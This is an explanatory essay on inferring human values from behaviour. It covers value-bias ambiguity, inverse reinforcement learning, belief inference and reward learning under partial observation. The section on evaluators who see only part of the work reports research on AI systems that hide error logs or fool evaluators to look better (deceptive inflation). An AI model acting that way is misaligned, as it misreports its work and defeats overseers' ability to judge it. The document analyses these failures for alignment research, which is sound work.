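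Regret can measure how far a person falls short of their own values, so each reading also implies a figure for Ana's biases. Her regret is zero in every situation on the rational reading, and also on the indifferent one, where nothing is worth having. On the anti-rational reading, it is one point at every step. (Armstrong and Mindermann print this as −1, but their definition of regret makes it +1.) People who knew Ana would instead say that she is sensible about money, weak about doughnuts and hopeless with timetables, and that description requires a different figure for almost every situation.

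Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that systems trained on human behaviour may end up optimising for people's irrationalities. The rational reading is the extreme form of this error.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Every learner needs an inductive bias to choose among explanations that fit the data, as the "no free lunch" theorems show. Scientists prefer simple explanations, a habit known as Occam's razor, and this preference is enough to get around most of those theorems. One might hope that it also works for value learning, because "Tom likes parties but cares about his flatmate" sounds simpler than "Tom is wrong about everything".

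To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A program that outputs a decomposition of Tom's behaviour needs only one very short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output his policy. A program that outputs his policy needs only a few more short instructions, such as "score 1 for what the policy does" and "pick the highest score", to output each degenerate decomposition. So no decomposition, however good, can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

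Suppose the shortest decomposition of Tom's behaviour takes a million bits and the extra instructions take at most 50. Then each of the three degenerate decompositions takes at most 1,000,050 bits, which is close to the minimum whatever the intended decomposition turns out to be.

More worryingly, the same reasoning shows that simplicity hardly distinguishes Tom's values from their exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of his true reward function and also reverse the planner, so that it seeks out what it used to avoid, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The description grows by a few instructions at most.

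The length of a program depends on the programming language, which limits what the proof shows. Someone could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the correct decomposition of Tom. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few operations their proof uses be short to write. That seems fair for ordinary languages, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

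Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. A measure that counts running time as well as length might penalise the rational reading, because its planner has to check every available action against the policy. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix that the indifferent reading takes no longer to run than the policy itself, and that the other two can be almost as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. The planner can then detect that the code only checks for agreement with the policy, and run the policy directly. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help either, because each degenerate reading keeps one of the two trivial. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three readings, but would allow mixtures, such as a Tom who is indifferent in half of his situations and perfectly rational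 in the rest.

This shows that degenerate decompositions are close to the minimum complexity. But a preference for simplicity misleads the agent only if the intended decomposition is also somewhat more complex than that minimum, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They can't prove it because they have no formal definition of the intended decomposition, and having one would largely solve the problem.

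Their case for the conjecture rests on how much detail a good account of someone's biases needs. In a well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. This is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. To correct for it, an agent needs to know how strong the effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in this particular buyer. People also disagree about what counts as rational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An agent that adopts one of these views is adding an assumption that the behaviour doesn't contain.

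People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Judging mistakes feels easy, as recognising a face does, because people don't notice the work their brains are doing. They notice the difficulty only when they try to write the method down.

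### The chocolate auction

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates the problem with a buyer who bids for chocolate. In this second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so people do best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour", and reads out a random high or low number before each sale. The buyer values their preferred chocolate at £8 and the other at £5, and the description and the number each move a bid by £3 (the figures here are invented).

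Consider first a buyer who prefers milk chocolate, ignores the descriptions, and is subject to anchoring:

| | After a high number | After a low number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Sweet" milk chocolate | £8 + £3 = £11 | £8 − £3 = £5 |
| "Sour" dark chocolate | £5 + £3 = £8 | £5 − £3 = £2 |

Another buyer might prefer dark chocolate but be swayed by the descriptions as well as the numbers. The word "sweet" raises the value they put on milk chocolate from £5 to £8, and "sour" lowers the value they put on dark chocolate from £8 to £5. The random number then shifts each bid by £3, so all four bids match the table. Nobody could tell the two buyers apart by their bids, even though they have opposite tastes.

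Armstrong adds that either influence could also be part of what the buyer values. Someone may enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard, and be willing to pay £3 for the pleasure. Someone may really enjoy chocolate more when it has an appealing description, as a placebo can sometimes work on a patient who knows what it is. This gives six combinations of planner and reward function, all with the same bids:

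| What the buyer values | What biases the buyer | What to give them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| milk chocolate | numbers | milk |
| milk chocolate, and naming prices near numbers they hear | nothing | milk |
| dark chocolate | numbers and descriptions | dark |
| dark chocolate, and naming prices near numbers they hear | descriptions | dark |
| dark chocolate, and appealing descriptions | numbers | dark, under a better name |
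| dark chocolate, appealing descriptions, and naming prices near numbers they hear | nothing | dark, under a better name |

Another experiment could let the buyer choose the number that the auctioneer reads out. A buyer who enjoys bidding close to that number should ask for a low one, because they can then have their pleasure while bidding less. A buyer who knows that numbers bias them should ask for the amount they already meant to bid, and one who doesn't know should pick at random. A random choice would suggest that anchoring was a bias.

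Armstrong thinks this experiment works only because people assume that buyers want money, treat one pound like another, and are fairly good at getting what they want. An agent without these assumptions can still treat the buyer as fully rational by supposing that the buyer also enjoys choosing numbers at random when asked for one. Although this sounds contrived to people, Armstrong thinks "the buyer wants to do everything they do" is a shorter description than a realistic mixture of tastes and biases. Its advantage grows as experiments cover more situations, because a realistic account has to get the size of each bias right every time. He expects other wrong descriptions to beat the true one as well, such as that of a nearly rational buyer with a single bias against naming numbers they have just heard.

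He is right that the theorem holds whatever experiments are run, because an experiment only adds situations to the known policy and the theorem applies to the larger policy too. Experiments rule out particular explanations, such as the original explanation that the buyer likes nearby numbers, but a patched version always replaces each one. His further claim, that the patched versions stay simpler than the truth, depends on the same conjecture as before.

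### Would a simplicity search find the right answer first?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for AI forecasting, disputed that conjecture. He pointed out that Armstrong and Mindermann build every degenerate decomposition out of the policy, so describing any of them requires describing the policy. The shortest way to describe Tom's policy may be to describe his real values and his real way of choosing, then apply the second to the first. If so, each degenerate decomposition contains the intended one plus extra instructions, and a search that starts with the shortest programs would reach the intended decomposition first.

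Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate decompositions are near the minimum complexity, but nothing they proved rules out the intended decomposition being the simplest. A small margin would be enough, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the intended decomposition takes 1,000,000 bits and the degenerate ones take 1,000,050, the prior favours the intended one over each rival by about a quadrillion to one.

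Kokotajlo also thought that the arguments for the conjecture prove too much, because similar arguments would apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with initial conditions and laws that act on them. A degenerate theory has no initial conditions and a single law, that everything happens exactly as it did. This theory is nearly as short as the shortest real one. The real laws are also complicated, and physicists have not finished finding them. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

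Armstrong answered that physicists are mainly trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to learning Tom's policy. They could finish that job with unlimited data and computing power, but someone with a perfect model of Tom's behaviour would still have to decide which parts of it were mistakes. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need to separate laws from conditions. To work out whether a war would have followed if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, they have to change the conditions and keep the laws the same, whereas the degenerate theory would predict no change.

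Armstrong's stronger answer is that the intended decomposition contains more information than Tom's policy alone. It determines both his policy and how biased he is in every situation, so it must be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Armstrong compared this with compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture and another unpacks into the same picture plus an unrelated one, the second file has to be larger. If Tom's biases take 5,000 bits on top of his policy, the intended decomposition takes 1,005,000 bits, which is longer than all three degenerate ones.

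The comparison holds only if the second picture is unrelated to the first. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needed to show. If the shortest program for Tom's behaviour already contains his values and his way of choosing as separate parts, then describing his biases takes little extra code. Armstrong conceded that this was possible, but said that it needed support and that nobody has yet found a simple way to get from behaviour to biases. The lack of a known method is weak evidence, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

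The reversed decomposition causes trouble even if Kokotajlo is right about the rest. He replied that a search would reach the original before the reversal, since people get the reversal by modifying the original. This assumes that the intended version is the one without the minus signs, but which sign is simpler may depend on how the brain works. Suppose a brain works by keeping some discomfort signal low. The simplest description of that brain has a planner that minimises and a number that measures discomfort. An agent that took that number for the person's values would try to make them as uncomfortable as possible.

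Kokotajlo disputed the argument but suspected, for a different reason, that simplicity is not enough. He thought the shortest account of a person's behaviour probably has many parts, none of them labelled "values" or "planner", so people would have to argue about which parts an agent should serve and which it should improve on. He gave the example of a man who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives it ineffectively, and makes sure that others see. His behaviour could be explained by real concern plus an excuse for each lapse, or more simply by a wish to have people think he cares. People who believe in his concern will say that the simpler explanation is wrong, and so that simplicity failed as a guide, while people who accept that explanation will say that simplicity led to the right answer.

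Part of the remaining question is whether the process in the brain that produces behaviour has a part that corresponds to values. Observing behaviour can't answer that, but looking inside the brain might. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but Bob is betting as though he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, having worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, having judged his hand from his confidence. The two motives give exactly opposite reward functions but lead to the same action.

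Her algorithm would show which it was, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if she will probably lose. This works only if someone knows that the part labelled "estimate from cards" really does that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain the way programmers label the parts of a program.

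### What behaviour reveals about a rational person

Other researchers ask how much an agent can learn about a person's rewards if it assumes that the person is rational, which is an easier question. A reward function is identifiable if the evidence leaves only one candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish their problem, ambiguity about the planner, from two older ones. First, doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which option is best, so no evidence could reveal such differences and they do no harm. Second, behaviour in one environment may fit several reward functions that differ in substance, but an agent can separate them by watching an optimal person in enough other environments. Watching more environments doesn't remove ambiguity about the planner.

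*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists have handled the case where people are rational. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to, with some variation that looks random from outside. Even then, a person's policy does not uniquely determine their rewards, beliefs and patience. If a person faces ten situations with two actions in each, a complete record of their behaviour supplies ten numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation, but the rewards alone make up twenty unknowns, one for each action in each situation.

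Some of the reward functions that fit equally well have very different consequences. Suppose that Ana walks home from work. At a gate she can take a path through the park, which costs her 1 in effort, or the road, which costs 2, and being home is worth 10. She takes the path, for a total of 9 against 8. Now add a bonus of 4 for taking the path and a penalty of 4 for walking on from the park. The totals are unchanged and so is her choice. In general, ignoring impatience, anyone can attach an arbitrary number h to each situation and change the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

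new reward = old reward + h(s′) − h(s)

The person loses on leaving a situation whatever they gained on entering it. But suppose the council reroutes the path so that it loops back to the gate. Ana takes the road under the original reward function, but under the altered one each lap earns her 4 for an effort of 1, so an agent acting on her behalf would have her walk round the loop for ever.

Observing her in both environments would expose the difference. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify a rational person's rewards, up to a constant, if the effects of actions differ enough between them. Economists often instead assume that they know the reward for one action in every situation, for example that leaving a shop without buying anything is worth zero. This assumption determines the remaining rewards exactly. If it is false, the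 model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are wrong, and its predictions for a new environment may be too.

The survey also describes a reading similar to the fully rational one, in which the reward for each action equals the logarithm of how often the person takes it. These rewards always fit the data perfectly, and under these rewards the person behaves optimally. Rawat and Rust present this as a warning that a perfect fit doesn't show that the rewards are the true ones.

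Random variation in choices also raises the question of bias. If Ana buys a doughnut on three days out of four, her cravings may change from day to day and she may always satisfy the strongest, or she may have stable tastes and like to vary her choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the standard versions of these two explanations give the same choice probabilities when their scales match, so no record of choices could tell them apart. Older Bayesian methods treat the same variation as error. An assistant that assumes Ana's cravings change should find out each morning what she wants, while one that assumes she makes errors should bring a doughnut every day.

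*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a game in which one player responds to another's strategy. It aims only for a reward function that leads to roughly the same responses as the true one, rather than the exact rewards. Even that can be impossible to find from a single fixed pair of strategies. Such a function is enough to predict a player, but a value learner needs to know what would be good for that player.

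These methods can still be useful where people choose fairly well. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%. Drivers know their usual roads well and have little reason to make their own journeys worse. Treating them as nearly rational therefore introduces little error, but the same assumption would be a poor guide to what a smoker wants.

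The rational case also depends on what the agent assumes about beliefs. Economists commonly assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities, which would rule out the possibility that Ana thought the salad bar was shut. If they take the reward as known, they can sometimes infer beliefs from behaviour instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took the reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and used the direction of the players' serves to infer how likely they thought each serve was to win.

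## How can the agent work out what a person knows?

The tennis researchers at least knew what the players wanted, but Ana's assistant doesn't know what she wants for lunch or what she believed about the salad bar. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the agent knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation. But the agent must have learned that he hates them from something else he did or said, and interpreting that required an assumption about what he believed at the time.

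### Solving for beliefs and desires together

Philosophers studied this problem before AI researchers did. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charge of each particle in his body, and has to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis asks how far the physical facts determine the answer, and by what principles, rather than how anyone could do this in practice. His interpreter has more information than the agent in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which knows only a person's behaviour, but still needs principles that connect physical facts to beliefs and desires.

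Lewis proposes six principles, two of which matter most for separating beliefs from desires. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his action should have the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis prefers a version of Charity that allows for Karl's history over a cruder one that would give him the interpreter's own opinions. Lewis's version assumes that Karl and the interpreter learn from evidence in roughly the same way and share roughly the same basic values, so they differ mainly because they have seen different things. The interpreter should therefore attribute to Karl the errors that anyone would have made with his evidence. If the salad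 bar had its blinds half down when Ana walked past, this version of Charity supports interpreting her as having thought it was shut.

Karl's speech provides more evidence, but Lewis needs further principles to use it. One is that the sentences Karl could be prompted to say normally express his beliefs, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret.

Rationalization requires the interpreter to find good reasons for whatever Ana does, which makes it hard to conclude that she was tempted. Lewis avoids this by asking only that people conform to his principles "for the most part, more or less". But to decide whether Ana was tempted or misinformed, an assistant needs to know how far people depart from these principles and in which situations, and Lewis's principles don't specify either.

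Lewis also thinks that these principles implicitly define belief and desire, so that something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits them. If he is right, an agent that used very different principles would not be attributing beliefs to Karl at all. Because the principles define concepts that everyone shares, Lewis insists that they come from common sense. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that asking about Karl alone would be right only if Karl were a unique being. An agent that watches Ana can likewise draw on what it knows about other people who walk past salad bars.

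### When choices cannot fix a probability

Suppose that the assistant takes Rationalization as strictly as possible and treats Ana as someone who always maximises expected utility. It has then settled the planner, which caused the trouble in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It still can't work out her beliefs from her choices, because the value she expects from an action a is

Σₛ P(s) × U(s, a)

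where s ranges over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the probability she gives to each, and U(s, a) is what the action is worth to her in that state. Her choices depend only on the products. If she is 80% sure that the salad bar is shut, an observer who thinks she is 80% sure that it is open can still predict everything she does. The observer only has to divide all her utilities in the open state by four and multiply all her utilities in the shut state by four.

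Leonard Savage proved that someone whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as though they had a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. Those choices reveal a unique set of probabilities only if each outcome is worth the same in every state. People often take the theorem to establish uniqueness without this condition, but Savage's axioms don't rule out every case in which an outcome's worth depends on the state, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility. In Ana's case, it is reasonable to assume that the worth doesn't change, since a doughnut tastes the same whether or not the salad bar is open.

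Health insurance shows why the assumption is not always safe. Suppose a policy costs £100 and pays £1,000 if the buyer falls ill. If a pound is worth the same to her in sickness and in health, she should buy the policy only if she thinks her risk is above 10%. If a pound is worth three times as much to her when she is ill, she should buy it at any risk above about 3.6%. Suppose the second case is true and she buys the policy. An agent that knows her real risk is 5%, but assumes a pound is always worth the same to her, will conclude that she overestimates her risk. It has mistaken a value for a false belief, and might try to talk her out of a policy that suits her.

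An agent can't use a person's purchases to separate how much a pound matters to her when she is ill from how likely she thinks illness is. Decision theorists have therefore proposed using preferences that choices don't reveal, such as how she would compare having £1,000 while ill with having £1,000 while well. Someone could ask her to make this comparison, even though nobody can offer it to her as a real choice.

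### Ana hears that the salad bar is open

The assistant can make progress if it makes some assumptions about how Ana behaves under each explanation of her purchase. Suppose that before the purchase it assigns a probability of 0.4 to her preferring doughnuts, 0.3 to temptation and 0.3 to a false belief that the salad bar is shut. It also estimates how likely she would be to buy a doughnut in each case. After she buys one, it multiplies each prior by the corresponding estimate, which gives 0.36, 0.15 and 0.24, and divides each product by their total, 0.75.

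The next day a colleague tells Ana that the salad bar is open, and she goes there. This would be surprising if she preferred doughnuts, and unsurprising if she had only been misinformed. (All these figures are invented.)

| Reading | Prior | Chance of buying the doughnut | After the purchase | Chance of going to the salad bar once told | After the visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
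| Temptation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| False belief | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

After the purchase, the assistant's best explanation was that Ana preferred doughnuts. After the visit, it infers that she was probably misinformed. If she had heard the news and bought another doughnut, the probability that she preferred doughnuts would have risen to 0.77, and the probability that she had a false belief would have fallen to 0.06.

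A second assistant assumes people always know the opening hours, so it has only two explanations for Ana's choices. After the purchase, it gives 0.71 to preference and 0.29 to temptation. When Ana goes to the salad bar, her apparent preference for doughnuts no longer explains her behaviour well. The assistant's probability for temptation rises to 0.68, so it interprets her ignorance as a bias. It may start ordering her lunch in the morning to protect her from a weakness she doesn't have, even though the colleague has already solved her problem. More evidence of the same kind won't correct the assistant, because it gave false belief a probability of zero, and Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero.

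The first assistant would have learned much less from only watching her buy lunch. Each ordinary purchase multiplies the odds of preference against false belief by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, whereas her one visit after hearing the news divided them by nine. It would take 19 more doughnut purchases to cancel that, assuming she learned nothing in the meantime. An assistant that wants to find out what Ana knew should therefore look for moments when she gets new information, or give her the information.

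The calculation assumes that the news changed only what Ana believed. If the colleague also invited her along, or gave her the news in a tone that made her feel guilty about doughnuts, she might have gone even if she already knew the opening hours. The chance in the temptation row would then be higher than 0.5, and her visit would be weaker evidence that she hadn't known them.

### Beliefs and impatience in one calculation

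Ana's table lists the readings as alternatives, but someone can be both misinformed and easily tempted. Evans and colleagues built a program that infers both, along with the person's preferences. It describes each possible person by a belief about the world, a utility function, a strength of impatience, an amount of random noise and a type, and it updates the probability of each combination as it observes the person's actions. The type specifies whether the person is biased towards immediate rewards and, if so, whether they anticipate it. Alice, the diner who ended up at the doughnut shop, is what economists call "naive", because she didn't foresee that she would give in. Another diner, Beth, has similar tastes and the same impatience but is "sophisticated", meaning that she predicts her own lapses. She takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnuts.

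The researchers then add a closed noodle shop along the detour, which weakens the evidence of self-control, because Beth may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. What she believed about the shop affects what the agent can learn about her taste for noodles. A strong liking for noodles explains her route well if she was confident that the shop was open, but her route is no evidence about her taste for them if she knew it was shut. The agent therefore learns how her belief and her preference are connected before it learns either one.

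When the researchers showed the detour to 40 people and asked them to explain it, the three most common kinds of explanation matched the three that the program rated highest: a false belief about the noodle shop, a preference, and a plan to avoid temptation. As with Alice's walk, the temptation explanation ranked below the other two. It works only if Beth's liking for the café falls within a narrow range. If she liked it much more than doughnuts, she could have walked straight past the doughnut shop without risk of giving in, and if she liked it much less, she would have gone directly for doughnuts.

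This shows that a program can consider both ignorance and temptation instead of attributing every odd choice to just one of them. The test used a small grid of streets and a list of possible errors that the researchers had chosen, and the program began by treating all values of each setting as equally likely. The researchers also judged its answers by comparing them with people's. People who watch a stranger's walk may share the same wrong assumption about what the stranger knew, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the program was right. Evans and colleagues called a better standard a priority for further work.

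### Evaluators who see only part of the work

False beliefs matter even more when the person is judging the agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns a reward function from their choices. The usual method assumes that these evaluators saw everything the AI did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when they see only part of it. They assume that an evaluator who sees an observation o, such as a log file, forms a belief about what really happened and estimates the value of the work from that belief. The chance of preferring o to another observation o′ is then

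σ(β × (expected value given o − expected value given o′))

where σ converts a difference into a probability and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better option. A system that ignores the evaluator's limited view learns how good the work looks instead of how good it is.

Their main example is an AI that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all installations succeed and that a success is worth 6. A failure is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −8 if the error stays hidden, and skipping the job is worth 0. If the log is blank, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the AI skipped the job. The evaluator therefore values a blank log at 0.1 × −8 = −0.8.

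| What the AI does | True average value | How good it looks on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries, and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | −1 | 2.6 |
| Skips the job | 0 | −0.8 |

Training would favour hiding the errors, the worst of the three options. It would stop favouring this only if the evaluator suspected that at least 62.5% of blank logs hid a failure.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves the log blank. An evaluator who assumes that a blank log means the AI did nothing will reward the AI for producing long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

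They call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the truly best policy and makes the evaluator overestimate its work by more on average. It shows overjustification if it does worse work than the truly best policy but makes the evaluator underestimate its work by less. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything. They prove that a policy trained on appearances must show at least one of these failures if it is not truly best and the truly best policy is not the best-looking one.

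The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is really worse, so the left-hand side is larger for the trained policy. The right-hand side must be larger too, so the trained policy has a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines the log. It also assumes that evaluators are otherwise sensible, which Lang and colleagues call optimistic.

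Lang and colleagues show that telling the system exactly what evaluators believe helps but is not always enough. In the example above, a system given the evaluator's 10% and 90% probabilities still learns only that a blank log is worth −0.8 on average. That fits the true values of −8 for a hidden failure and 0 for a skipped job, but it also fits 10 for a hidden failure and −2 for a skipped job, since 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × −2 = −0.8. A system that settled on the second pair would hide failures even with an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs.

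Their general result describes all the value functions that fit the same feedback. If G gives the true value of each course of events and the matrix B lists what the evaluator believes after each observation, another function fits equally well exactly when it has the form

G + G′ + c, where B × G′ = 0

Here c is a constant, which doesn't affect what the system should do, and G′ is any change that some reward function could produce and that averages out to zero under every belief the evaluator could form. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity. In some environments the only such change is zero, so the feedback determines the values completely. For those environments, they also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead only to small errors in the inferred values.

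Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of the software examples with a simulated evaluator. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy in three of them, while training that ignored it found the best policy in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. The correction can work in small simulations, but it requires the evaluator's exact beliefs, which a real developer would not have.

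*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, the broader properties that people care about, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. The paper starts from a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but the evaluators approved because they believed it had grasped the ball. A system that accounts for this belief can interpret their approval as approval of grasping the ball, not of hovering in front of the camera.

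In this model, the person's values attach a number to each feature of an event. The event's true value is the sum of the numbers for the features it really has, and the evaluator's rating is the sum for the features it seems to have. Suppose an evaluator gives 10 to a video in which the hand seems to be near the ball and holding it, and 2 to one in which the hand is clearly near the ball but not holding it. Being near must then be worth 2, and holding 8. If the hand in the first video was not in fact holding the ball, the system can correct that video's score from 10 to 2.

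The correction was possible because the second video separated the two features. If the camera had created the same illusion every time, the system would have learned only that the two features are worth 10 together. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the values if each possible event's combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes in after some observation. They call such a model of the evaluator complete. The evaluator's beliefs can be false as long as they vary enough and the system knows what they are.

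That last condition is demanding. A system that wrongly assumes the evaluator was fooled makes the opposite mistake. If she saw that the hand had not reached the ball and was praising a good approach, the system would interpret her praise as approval of a grasp that never happened. Lang and Forré also point out that a belief model whose only feature is "goodness" fits any evaluator but is of no use, because nobody could specify it without already knowing what she values. They suggest building useful models from large pretrained AI systems, and show that an approximate model can be good enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion.

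### Mistaking a means for an end

An agent can know exactly what someone believed about the present and still be wrong about what they expected to happen next. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but thinks they are good for her, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In the second case, her choice combines a desire for good health with a belief about how to get it.

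The same confusion can arise in an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, in which Miriam gets a flu jab because she doesn't want flu. An agent that infers a reward directly from her choice may conclude that she values vaccination for its own sake. It then has no reason to protect her from flu in other ways. It would also keep arranging jabs if they stopped working, because it has mistaken her belief that the jab prevents flu for one of her goals.

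This can turn out badly, even though an agent that values the steps towards a goal will at least take them, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state environment. In a version with invented figures, a day at work is worth 0, a day at the airport is worth −1 and a day on holiday is worth 100. On any working day, someone who tries to get away has a 1% chance of reaching the airport. From there she can go on holiday for a day, after which she returns to work. An agent that serves her well takes every chance of a holiday, so a full cycle lasts 102 days on average and is worth 99, or about 0.97 a day.

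Suppose the agent gives the airport a reward of 5 because it has noticed that she is always pleased to get there. It calculates that the full cycle is worth (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 a day, while staying at the airport is worth 5 a day, so it keeps her there forever. Her true average reward is then −1 a day, the lowest any policy could produce.

Marklund and colleagues define this kind of error as a learned reward that lies somewhere between the true reward r and the value V, where the value of a state includes everything the person expects to follow from it. Ignoring changes of scale, it has the form

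learned reward = (1 − β) × r + β × V

They prove that in their environment any fixed degree of confusion β above zero leads to the worst outcome if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. The danger comes from combining a very good state that the agent can rarely reach with an unpleasant step towards it that the agent can repeat without limit.

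Common methods for learning rewards from choices can produce this confusion. They assume that someone comparing two short clips of behaviour considers only what happens within the clips, but people also care where each clip leaves things. In an example from Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025), a robot is looking for treasure. Someone who compares two clips in which it hasn't reached the treasure will prefer the one in which it moves closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way between single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, the usual method learns V instead of r. In the holiday example, it would score work at 0, the airport at about 97 and the holiday at about 99. The last two scores differ by only about 2, whereas the true difference between a day at the airport and a day on holiday is 101.

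Something similar happened in a 2017 experiment that Van Roy describes. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from people's comparisons of short clips. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top and stopped. This fits the explanation well, although it is a single game and a confused reward may not have been the only cause.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), by Marklund and Van Roy, proposes a different model of how people choose. It scores a clip by the rewards within it plus the value the person expects from its final state, and a system can learn both from choices. This lets the agent represent the person's expectations separately from their goals. But Marklund and colleagues think that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and their example shows that a small error can cause serious harm.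 Their theorem covers only that example, an environment with three states, and they leave open how many real environments resemble it. They also expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for most real cases.

### Values about things that may not exist

All these methods assume that the agent and the person divide the world up in compatible ways. Van Roy notes that people may assign rewards to states in their own minds that don't match the states in the agent's model, so the agent has to learn both what the person's states are and how much each one is worth. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people value things as their own model of the world represents them, and that these things may not correspond to anything in the agent's model.

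People don't directly observe most of what they care about. They see a smiling face and infer that someone is happy. They can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet, but their choices won't show it if nothing they do affects those strangers. Wentworth calls these inferred things latent variables. He also stresses that people care about what these variables actually are, so someone who wants her friends to be happy wants more than to believe that they are.

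If an agent shows people pictures of possible futures and asks which they prefer, they will rank a future with a hidden genocide as highly as one without, because, like the evaluators who see a blank log, they can judge only what they are shown. The agent may then learn to keep mass killings out of the news. The agent could instead pursue what people value rather than what they think they are getting, but Wentworth objects that this makes sense only if the things they value exist. It is unclear, for example, what an agent should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

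If a person cares whether ghosts are happy or sad, the agent could use the person's model of the world, but it would then be planning with a false model. If it used its own, more accurate model, which contains no ghosts, the person's values about ghosts would have nothing to apply to. Steinhardt and Evans had earlier warned about agents with a false model of the person. Wentworth thinks this problem is more fundamental, because the false model is the person's own and no designer can choose a better one for them.

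Asking people to judge the agent's actions instead of the outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. They would have to predict what the actions would lead to, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world at all. Wentworth gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to someone from before modern science.

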